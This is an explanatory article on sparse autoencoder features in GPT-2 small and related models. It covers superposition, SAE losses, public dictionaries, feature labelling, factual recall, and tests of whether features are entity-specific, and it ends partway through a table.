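# Polysemantic and entity-specific features in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and other small language models

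## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes for a word and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few components, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has an activation, a number that is zero on most words, and a decoder direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to the sum when it is active. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use sparse autoencoders in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing a person can name.

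In small models such as GPT-2, many features have a short and fairly accurate description, but the description is often of a particular person, place or word rather than anything general. Some features also respond to several unrelated things.

### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In each layer, 12 attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, using hidden units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

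GPT-2 small is a very weak model by the standards of 2026. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied it alongside two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but left it out of their text-generation experiments because it did not consistently produce coherent text, and out of their benchmarks because it scored close to chance. But Bloom (2024) chose it for *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* because researchers had already studied it so extensively that it had become a standard model to examine. It also takes little compute to run. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran 300 prompts through the model and one of Bloom's dictionaries on a laptop in about ten minutes. Its features are already available to inspect on Neuronpedia, a public website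 that catalogues features and lists eight releases for GPT-2 small, two of them from November 2026.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Early work on image models found some neurons with clear meanings, but many others were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to two or more unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a one-layer language model they trained, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to tell what a model is processing from the activity of such a neuron.

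The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If a model gives each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, reading one concept picks up a little interference from every other concept present, because the directions overlap slightly. This does little harm when few concepts are present at once, which is usual in ordinary text, where most sentences contain no Korean and no HTTP requests. A model can therefore do better by representing many rare concepts with some noise than by representing a few of them cleanly. A single neuron then contributes to many of the directions, so it responds to many concepts.

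Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which activations were so sparse that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This result depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimise. Under squared error, a neuron that responds to one input can do as well as a polysemantic one or better,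 which is one attraction of using squared error to train the autoencoder.

In late 2026 several researchers questioned how polysemantic neurons are. One was Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He found that after ordinary improvements to the architecture of Inception v1, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons growing outward from one starting point. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay had a mixed reception, and Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI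 models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Later measurements lend the essay some support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one role or one dominant role, while some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs without adding two concepts at once. In their example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name John both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Months before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,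 had reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

All of this work concerns MLP neurons, whereas most of the public GPT-2 dictionaries decompose the residual stream. The arithmetic argument for superposition is hard to dispute there, because GPT-2 has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens using 768 numbers. Cammarata's challenge is strongest on the separate question of whether the model arranges those tokens arbitrarily or according to an understandable plan.

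### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write *x* for the vector at one token. A sparse autoencoder first computes an activation for every feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature. Multiplying a row by the centred vector $x - b_d$ gives a score, which is high when the vector points the way the row does. The bias $b_e$ raises or lowers the score needed for a feature to activate, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

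$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, and $f_i$, the feature's activation, is how much of that direction to add. The directions usually have length one, so the activation alone determines the size of the contribution. There are many more features than dimensions, so many different combinations of features would rebuild the same vector. The requirement that few features be active singles out one of them.

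The traditional way to impose this demand is an L1 penalty, a charge on the sum of the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its activation. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), raising the weight λ leaves fewer features active but loses information, while lowering it makes the reconstruction more accurate but the features harder to interpret. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token.

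The alternative is TopK, which Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, set out next to the standard form:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)\big)$$

The encoder keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This caps the number of active features at *k*, so no sparsity penalty is necessary. The cap is the same for simple and complicated tokens, whereas under an L1 penalty the number of active features can vary from token to token.

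In a toy example with two dimensions and three features, the decoder directions are (1, 0) for "Paris", (−0.6, 0.8) for "piano" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "rain". The rows of the encoder are the same three vectors, and all the biases are zero. The model's vector at the token "piano" is (−1.2, 1.6).

| Feature | Encoder score | After ReLU | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −1.2 | 0 | none |
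| piano | 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6) |
| rain | 0.72 − 1.28 = −0.56 | 0 | none |

One feature is active and the reconstruction is exact. The first coordinate, viewed alone like a single neuron, is polysemantic even though the features are not, because it equals −0.6 for both one unit of "piano" and one unit of "rain".

The two sparsity rules give slightly different activations for this token. With λ = 0.1, an activation of 2.0 has zero squared error and a penalty of 0.2. An activation of 1.95 has a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, so the L1 loss is lower at the slightly wrong value. An L1 penalty therefore shrinks the activations of the features it keeps, while TopK with *k* = 1 leaves this one at 2.0.

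Reconstruction becomes less accurate when concepts occur together. If "Paris" and "piano" are both present with strength one, the vector is (0.4, 0.8). Both features score 0.4, and the reconstruction is (0.16, 0.32), which has the right direction but only 40% of the correct length. Training can fix this pair by changing the encoder rows to (1, 0.75) for "Paris" and (0, 1.25) for "piano", which recover both strengths exactly. But if "Paris" and "rain" occur together, the vector is (0.4, −0.8). The new "Paris" row gives −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the "Paris" feature is inactive even though the concept is present. Three features fit into two dimensions only if they rarely occur together, and training determines which combinations the encoder handles accurately.

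Both rules aim to rebuild the vector, which may be the wrong target. Reconstruction error weights each number in the vector by its size, regardless of its effect on the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 small and ran the remaining layers. They kept the L1 penalty but trained the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's original output and the new one. At layer 6, when dictionaries harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts, the ordinary one used 69.4 active features per token and the end-to-end one used 27.5. However, the later layers may reach the same output by a different path. A second version, which also penalises reconstruction error in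 those layers, stayed closer to the original computation and used 36.8 features. The features in a dictionary therefore depend on the training target as well as on the language model.

### The public dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Most published findings about features in GPT-2 small come from a handful of dictionaries by different makers. These dictionaries also differ in where in the model they are applied, how many features they have, and which sparsity rule they use. All three matter. The location matters because a dictionary can only describe information present at that point in the model.

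| Dictionary | Site | Features per layer | Sparsity rule | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, February 2024 | Residual stream entering each of the 12 layers | 24,576 | L1 penalty | 12 to 71 |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Residual stream after each layer, among other sites | 32,768, with a larger set of 131,072 | TopK, *k* = 32 | at most 32 |
| Apollo Research (Braun and colleagues), May 2024 | Residual stream entering layers 2, 6 and 10 | 46,080 at the start of training | L1 penalty with end-to-end loss | 27.5 and 36.8 at layer 6 |
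| Attention-output set, March 2024 | Outputs of the attention heads, all 12 layers | 24,576 or 49,152 | L1 penalty | 3 to 21 |
| Bloom's layer-8 series, July 2024 | Residual stream entering layer 8 | 768 to 98,304 | L1 penalty | varies with size |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call Bloom's set the de facto reference release. He trained it on 300 million tokens of web text. Its L0 rises from about 12 at the first layer to 71 at layer 9. Part of this rise comes from using one fixed value of λ, an explanation Bloom credits to Georg Lang. The vectors get longer from layer to layer, and squared error grows with the square of their length while the penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the same λ favors sparsity less strongly in later layers. The rise may therefore only partly reflect later layers holding more concepts per token. Replacing the original vector with Bloom's reconstruction raises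 GPT-2 small's prediction loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, so the reconstructions are good, but the features miss some of what the model uses.

OpenAI's dictionaries come in two widths, the wider of which has 131,072 features according to Neuronpedia. A copy of the narrower set, Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs*, loads with the same software as Bloom's, which makes comparisons easy, though layer numbering needs some care. The vector that leaves layer 1 is the vector that enters layer 2, so Chaudhary and Geiger list the Apollo dictionaries under layers 1, 5 and 9. Many of Apollo's 46,080 features are unused, or "dead" as researchers call them. At layer 6, only about 22,000 of the end-to-end features ever activated over 500,000 tokens, and only about 15,000 did in the version with the additional penalty.

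Unlike the others, the attention-output set decomposes what the attention heads bring in from earlier tokens, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained it and inspected 30 randomly chosen features in each layer. They judged 97% interpretable in layers 0, 2 and 4, 60% in layer 8, and 80% on average across all layers. These percentages are rough with only 30 features per layer, and Kissane and colleagues caution that human judgement may be flawed. The number of features varies by layer, and Neuronpedia lists 24,576 at layer 6 and twice as many at layer 7.

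Bloom made the layer-8 series to study feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. The smallest autoencoder in the series has 768 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature activates most strongly, a method Shu and colleagues call MaxAct. A person can then read the passages and look for what they share. On Neuronpedia, a language model usually does this instead. It receives the tokens with their activations and writes a short phrase, such as "numerical values preceded by the dollar sign" for one feature in the layer-8 series.

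A second method examines the feature's effect on the model's output. It compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's vector for each word in its vocabulary, and lists the words that the feature makes more likely. Bloom describes a layer 2 feature that responds to "President" and promotes the first names of presidents. Here the text that activates the feature differs from the words it promotes, and both are informative.

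A feature's label can be misleading. GPT-3.5 labeled one layer-1 feature in Bloom's set as terms for a physical structure or component, specifically the word "branch", while GPT-4o-mini labeled it as references to branches of organizations or concepts. A reader who saw only one of these labels would form a wrong idea of when the feature activates. The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also hide what happens at lower activations, and Bloom warns that pages built around them can be very misleading. Researchers can score a label by testing how well it predicts the feature's activations, but a high score does not rule out such mistakes.

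Feature 17,491 in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary, for example, has a Neuronpedia label that refers to cryptographic keys and key management, with an average score of 96 out of 100. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found it while testing GPT-2 small on sentences in which one person gives another an object. The feature barely activated when the object was a drink, a book or any of five other things, but activated strongly when it was "the keys", even though the sentences had nothing to do with encryption. The words the feature promotes include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these with cryptography, but each also completes a compound that begins with "key", such as "keystroke" or "keychain". A feature for the word "key" would explain both the activations on these sentences and the promoted words, and the label would then reflect the kind of text in which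 the strongest activations happened to occur.

### Narrow, composite and polysemantic features

Feature 17,491 has three properties that are easy to confuse. It activates on very little text, it may carry several associations at once, and it responds to two kinds of keys. A feature can have any of these properties without the others.

A narrow feature responds to a small range of inputs. The extreme case is an entity-specific feature, which responds to one particular person, place, thing or name. An example would be a feature for Albert Einstein that activates only on "Einstein" and "the author of relativity". Such a feature is monosemantic because it responds to one coherent concept, even though it is not general.

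A composite feature has a decoder direction that combines several concepts that regularly occur together in the training text, even if they aren't similar. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for German scientists and no separate features for "German" and "scientist". When this feature is active, it adds both concepts to the reconstruction, so switching it off can't remove one and keep the other. The feature best fits text where both concepts are present.

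A polysemantic feature activates on any one of several unrelated triggers, such as a citation or a line of Korean, and the triggers need never appear in the same passage. This makes its activation ambiguous. When a "German scientist" feature is active, both concepts are probably present, but when a "citation or Korean" feature is active, the activation alone doesn't show which of the two triggered it.

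The Einstein feature may well be composite too, because its direction can include "physicist", "German" and "twentieth century" at once. That would not make it polysemantic. Whether a feature is narrow or polysemantic depends on the inputs that activate it, even weakly, while whether it is composite depends on what its decoder direction contains. A list of top passages that all mention Einstein shows that the feature's strongest activations are narrow, but not whether its weaker activations are also narrow or whether the feature is composite.

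Kissane and colleagues did the fuller kind of check on a feature in a two-layer model called GELU-2L. The feature takes part in induction, the copying of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "black" came before "board" earlier on, the feature activates at the next "black" and predicts "board" again. It activates at any word that "board" has followed, but it predicts only "board". The researchers found hundreds of similar features for other words. To test whether the feature was monosemantic, they wrote a simple rule that detects the pattern and compared the rule with the feature in both directions. Strong activations almost always fitted the pattern, while some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature did not activate. In these places "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because another word was more likely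 to come next. By this test, a feature that predicts only one word is monosemantic, at least above its weakest activations.

The test works because the pattern is precisely defined. In other cases, whether a feature is monosemantic depends on what counts as one concept, as Tigges and colleagues point out for neurons. Feature 17,491 is monosemantic if the concept is the word "key", but polysemantic if door keys and encryption keys count as separate concepts. Even the neuron that responds to cats and cars can be interpreted in a second way, since Cammarata now holds that it detects a V shape found in both.

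## What do features in GPT-2 respond to when it recalls a fact?

A dictionary decomposes one token's vector at a time, so the features a researcher finds in "The capital of France is" depend on the token they inspect. GPT-2 splits this prompt into five tokens, one for each word. The vector at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones.

### From "The" to "is"

In the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", the tokens "The", "capital" and "of" come before the country, so their vectors and active features are identical in both. A researcher who compares the prompts at "capital" will find a perfect match, but it only shows that both prompts begin with the same words.

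The prompts first differ at the country. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied larger models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* and found that MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of a subject to the vector at the last token of its name, which they call enrichment. For France, the attributes might include its language, continent and capital. The features at "France" should therefore mostly describe the country, though they can also reflect the relation because "The capital of" comes earlier. In "France's capital is", the model processes "France" before any mention of a capital, so the features at "France" can't depend on the relation.

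The model predicts the answer at the last token, "is". Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches this token before information about the subject. Attention heads then usually extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's enriched vector.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested this order in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. For example, the last token's vector from a prompt about the language of Japan is copied into a prompt asking for the capital of France. If the vector carries only the relation, the new answer should be "French", but if it carries a finished answer, the new answer should be "Japanese". At the best middle layer of each model, 79 to 86% of the answers were of the "French"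 kind and at most 11% were of the "Japanese" kind, so the vector at that depth specified the relation but mostly not the country. The vector began to determine the specific answer 10 to 16 layers after it began to determine the relation.

The models had information about the country long before that, at the country's token. When Agarwal copied the vector at that token instead, 90 to 100% of the answers switched in the early and middle layers, compared with about 2.4% for the last token. In the late layers the pattern reversed. By then the models had already moved the relevant information to the last token, so changing the vector at the country's token made little difference.

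Several findings suggest that the relation comes mainly from the relation words. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined the attention heads in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) that promote the correct sport after "plays the sport of". Some heads draw mainly on the athlete's name, some mainly on the relation words, and some on both, though the boundaries between these groups are somewhat arbitrary. A head that draws mainly on the relation words gets little information about which athlete is named, so it can do little more than promote sports in general. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell five relations apart in Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when they used everything the heads bring to the token just before the answer, and about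 65% of the time when they used only what the heads bring from the subject's token. Guessing would give 20%.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) give the most detailed account for GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They combined 15 templates with 15 countries into 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". After each layer, they converted the last token's vector into word probabilities, as if it were the model's final output. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, the country became noticeable after layer 9, and the capital overtook it after layer 10. This fits the order in the larger models, where the specific answer became dominant between 62 and 89% of the way through the layers.

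Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, contribute most to the correct answer. Both attend mainly to the country and copy it to the last token. The layer 9 head also does part of the lookup, since its weights turn the vectors of countries into vectors that promote some capital cities. The MLP in layer 10 appears to complete the lookup. Lv and colleagues estimated a fixed component of its output and found that it points from the country toward the capital, with a cosine of 0.946. This is weaker evidence than such a high cosine would usually be, because they first projected the component onto the plane that contains the country's and the capital's directions. For any single country, a random direction in that plane would match as closely about one time in ten.

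GPT-2 small still rarely gives the right answer. The last layer shifts probability toward common words, and the model tends to continue with a safe word such as "not". The correct capital had a probability of 5.53%, which rose to 25.93% when Lv and colleagues suppressed the shift.

These layer numbers matter when using Bloom's dictionaries, which decompose the vector that enters each layer. At "is", the layer 10 dictionary is the first to receive a vector from which the country is easy to read. Only the layer 11 dictionary, the last in the set, receives one in which the capital is ahead. Bloom's layer-8 series comes before both important heads, so a researcher who uses it to look for a "Paris" feature at "is" will probably find nothing, even if it has many features for France at "France". However, converting vectors into word probabilities can miss information that the model stores in another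 form, so the earlier vectors at "is" may contain more than this method detects.

### Four features from GPT-2 small

The four features below come from Bloom's dictionaries. Each has at least two automatic labels, written by different language models.

| Feature | Labels | Some of the ten most promoted tokens | Share of tokens where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, no. 1049 | "European countries, with a focus on France"; "mentions of France and its variations" | "fries", "Alps", "Hollande", "Riv" | 0.036% |
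| Layer 2, no. 18805 | "capital cities or locations"; "references to various capital cities" | "capital", "punishment", "suburb", "city" | 0.014% |
| Layer 2, no. 914 | "proper nouns, specifically focusing on surnames"; "terms related to specific names or persons, particularly 'Townsend'" | "UTC", "coat", "Dial", "fork" | 0.022% |
| Layer 2, no. 2916 | "references to a specific person named 'Abe'"; "references to prominent individuals, specifically political figures" | "Shinzo", "Abe", "achev", "ijing" | 0.004% |

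Only one of the two labels for the France feature includes other European countries. The narrower label better fits the tokens that Neuronpedia lists as promoted, which almost all relate to France. Many of them follow "French" more naturally than "France", as in "French fries", "French Alps" and "French Riviera", so the feature probably responds to both words. "Paris" is not among the top ten promoted tokens, so if this feature helps GPT-2 small recall the capital, it probably does so indirectly, by marking the country for later heads and MLPs to use.

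Neuronpedia's two labels for the capital-cities feature agree, but both may be wrong. The feature promotes "punishment" almost as strongly as "capitals", and "punishment" often follows the word "capital" but has nothing to do with cities. The feature may therefore respond to the word "capital", in which case it should activate on the second token of "The capital of France is". If it responds to the names of capital cities, it should stay inactive throughout the prompt, which doesn't name one. In either case, it wouldn't be a feature for looking up capitals.

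Three models gave the third feature labels of very different breadth. One label was surnames, another was "Townsend", and the third was a vaguer description of names associated with individuals and preferences. The promoted tokens listed on Neuronpedia don't help, since "UTC", "coat" and "fork" fit none of these labels. The feature's activation frequency is more informative. It activates more than half as often as the France feature, and web text surely doesn't mention Townsend more than half as often as France, so the feature probably responds to more than "Townsend". But it activates on only about one token in 4,500, and surnames are far more common than that in news articles, so it probably responds to only a small fraction of surnames.

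The labels for the "Abe" feature differ in the same way, but here the narrow one looks better. The feature activates on about one token in 25,000, which is much too rare for a feature that responds to political figures in general. On Neuronpedia, the token it promotes most strongly is "Shinzo", the first name of Shinzo Abe, who was prime minister of Japan when OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text. It also promotes "ijing" and "achev", which complete "Beijing" and "Gorbachev". This suggests that its decoder direction includes something about world politics, even if only "Abe" activates it. A useful check would be whether the feature also activates on "Abe Lincoln", which would mean that it represents the name rather than the prime minister.

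### Testing whether a feature is specific

A label such as "Townsend" makes two claims: that the feature activates on Townsend, and that it activates on nothing else. Precision and recall test these claims separately. For the hypothesis that a feature is active exactly on mentions of X,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{mentions of X where the feature is active}}{\text{all tokens where the feature is active}}$$

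$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{mentions of X where the feature is active}}{\text{all mentions of X}}$$

An entity-specific feature should score high on both. Kissane and colleagues' check of the "board" feature worked in the same two directions.

Each of these Neuronpedia pages is based on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. In a sample of that size, the "Townsend" feature, for example, would be active on about 690 tokens at a rate of 0.022%. The other counts in the table are invented.

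| Hypothesis | Mentions in the sample | Mentions where active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Townsend" | 50 | 48 | 48 / 690 = 7% | 48 / 50 = 96% |
| Any surname | 30,000 | 621 | 621 / 690 = 90% | 621 / 30,000 = 2% |

With these counts, both labels would be wrong. The feature activates on almost every occurrence of Townsend, but most of its activations are on other words. Nearly all of those words are surnames, but the feature doesn't activate on 98% of surnames. The next step would be to look for a smaller group of surnames that accounts for most of the 690 activations.

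The result also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Suppose only 60 of the 690 activations exceed half of the feature's maximum, and 45 of those are on "Townsend". Above that level, precision is 45 / 60, or 75%, and recall is 45 / 50, or 90%, so the feature now looks quite specific. A model given only the top passages could label it "Townsend" even though it usually responds to something else. A claim that a feature is specific should state the activation level at which it holds.

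The two measures need different samples of text. To measure precision, a researcher can sample the feature's activations at random, including weak ones, and check what each falls on. To measure recall, they need a collection of mentions of X, and if the name is rare, they may have to search for passages that contain it. They also have to decide in advance what counts as a mention. If "the prime minister of Japan" counts as a mention of Abe, a feature that responds only to his name will have lower recall. The most useful test cases are near misses, such as "Townshend" for the "Townsend" feature or "Germany" for the France feature.

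### More general features in other models

Other features are more general. Some help to copy earlier words, and some of the best-studied respond to whether a model recognises an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found recognition features in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with over 2 billion parameters. They tested the model on facts about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

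They then measured how often each feature was active on the last token of an entity's name. For a feature that might detect known entities, they calculated a separation score:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ is the share of known entities on which the feature is active (its recall), and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same share for unknown entities. A feature active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. Unlike precision, this score doesn't depend on how common each group is. If known and unknown entities were equally common, the feature's precision would be 80 / 85, or 94%. With ten unknown entities for every known one, it would fall to 80 / 130, or 62%.

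To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the highest-ranked. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best known-entity feature activated on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the best unknown-entity feature activated on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The most general features were in the middle layers, with more specialised ones in earlier layers.

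The unknown-entity feature activated only 53% of the time on 283 song titles released after the model's training data ended, compared with 6% for the known-entity feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. Some of the titles may have been familiar anyway because they matched phrases in the training data. The features' activation had a negligible correlation with how predictable a token was, so predictability probably doesn't explain why they activated.

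These features also affect what the model does. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a made-up player. Part of the reason is that the heads that extract attributes in the last stage of factual recall paid less attention to an entity when Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction at its last token, and more when they added the known-entity direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

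Specific and general features may form a hierarchy. The abstract of the workshop version of *Do I Know This Entity?* reports that entity-specific features in earlier layers contribute directly to the recognition features. For example, features for LeBron James and San Francisco might both help activate the same known-entity feature. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how much recognition depends on entity-specific features. If the finding holds up, a dictionary with many entity-specific features in early layers would be compatible with general processing in later ones.

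The recognition features come from models much larger than GPT-2 small, but general features don't require a large model. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found general features in Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters. They trained dictionaries on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, and on its embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Then they looked for features that distinguish sentence openings such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park".

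To measure a feature's effect, they set it to its value in the other sentence and recorded how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed, across 367 verb pairs such as "is" and "are". In sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", changing the strongest embedding feature from its plural to its singular value moved the preference 64% of the way toward singular verbs. The reverse change moved it only 21% of the way toward plural verbs. Nearly all the noun features they found were active on plurals, which suggests that Pythia-70m marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default.

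Even these grammatical features are partly specific to certain kinds of words. One is most active on plural words for people, such as "women" and "children", another on objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. The first might detect plural nouns with high precision, but its recall would be low because it misses most objects. Altogether, Solinsky and Pakhomov identified eight embedding features in Pythia-70m that influence the verb. They found only three in Gemma 2 2B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, with one dominant feature in each model, even though they searched larger dictionaries.

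They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it by hand. In sentences like "The men that the dog sees", however, its normal activation followed "dog" rather than the subject, "men". A feature can therefore have a general effect on the output even if the model doesn't use it for the task being studied, so researchers also need to check when it normally activates.

### How many features are entity-specific?

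No published study appears to measure what share of GPT-2 small's features are entity-specific. The closest work is *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), which sorts 2,048 features, a twelfth of Bloom's layer 6 dictionary, into symbols, letters, digits and mixtures of these. A feature for "Townsend" and a feature for surnames would therefore both count as letters.

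Their selection would also miss many rare features, because they kept only those active on at least 0.1% of their 78,749 tokens of synthetic text, or about 79 tokens. All four features described above fall below that rate on ordinary web text, the France feature by a factor of about three and the "Abe" feature by a factor of 25. Entity-specific features are rare almost by definition, so this selection would probably underestimate their share.

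A count of the labels that mention a name would depend on which model wrote the labels, as the "Townsend" feature shows. Drawing features at random and applying the precision and recall test with fixed cut-offs would give a better estimate. With 400 features, the sampling error would be at most about 5 percentage points either way. The result would apply only to the layer and dictionary sampled. Until someone does this, the claim that many of GPT-2 small's features are entity-specific rests on examples, and no one can reliably say what percentage are.

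## Why does training favour features for specific entities?

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder measures only how well the features rebuild a vector and how active they are. It contains no information about people or places, but features for "France" and "Abe" still emerge. This is partly because, when several concepts usually occur together, one feature for the whole combination adds less to the loss than a separate feature for each.

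### The cost of rebuilding a sum

Suppose the vector at a token is the sum of *k* concepts, each a direction of length one at right angles to the others:

$$x = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k$$

A dictionary with one feature per concept rebuilds this vector exactly by giving all *k* features an activation of one, so the activations add up to *k*. Another dictionary might have a single feature that points along the whole sum. By Pythagoras's theorem the sum has length √*k*. Decoder directions have length one, so this feature's direction is the sum divided by √*k*, and it needs an activation of √*k*:

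$$x = \sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty. The penalty is λ*k* for the separate features and λ√*k* for the composite one, while L0 falls from *k* to 1. With four concepts and λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.2. If the activations instead shrink to the values that minimise the total loss, as they do under an L1 penalty, the total losses are 0.39 and 0.1975.

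The composite feature's advantage depends on the concepts occurring in fixed proportions. If one of two concepts is only half as strong as the other in some text, the composite feature on its own can't reproduce that ratio and leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. Separate features then give a lower loss unless λ is above about 0.36.

A TopK dictionary doesn't penalise the size of activations, but its cap on the number of active features creates a similar pressure. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries allow 32 active features, so a composite that replaces four features frees three places for other parts of the vector. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) measured the effect on artificial vectors built from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each. An autoencoder limited to an average of five active features per vector learned mixtures of correlated concepts. Its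 squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of exactly the right 50 concepts under the same cap.

In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct dictionary. An average of two concepts were present, and the cap on active features was 1.8. This slight shortage pulled the features away from the correct dictionary, and they prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when the cap is too low. They conclude that most dictionaries in common use allow too few active features. Their tests on a real language model used Gemma 2 2B, so whether 32 active features is too few for GPT-2 small remains open.

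### Colours, shapes and people

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with coloured shapes. Each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary can have a feature for each colour and each shape, or a feature for each pair, such as "blue square".

| | General features | Composite features |
|---|---|---|
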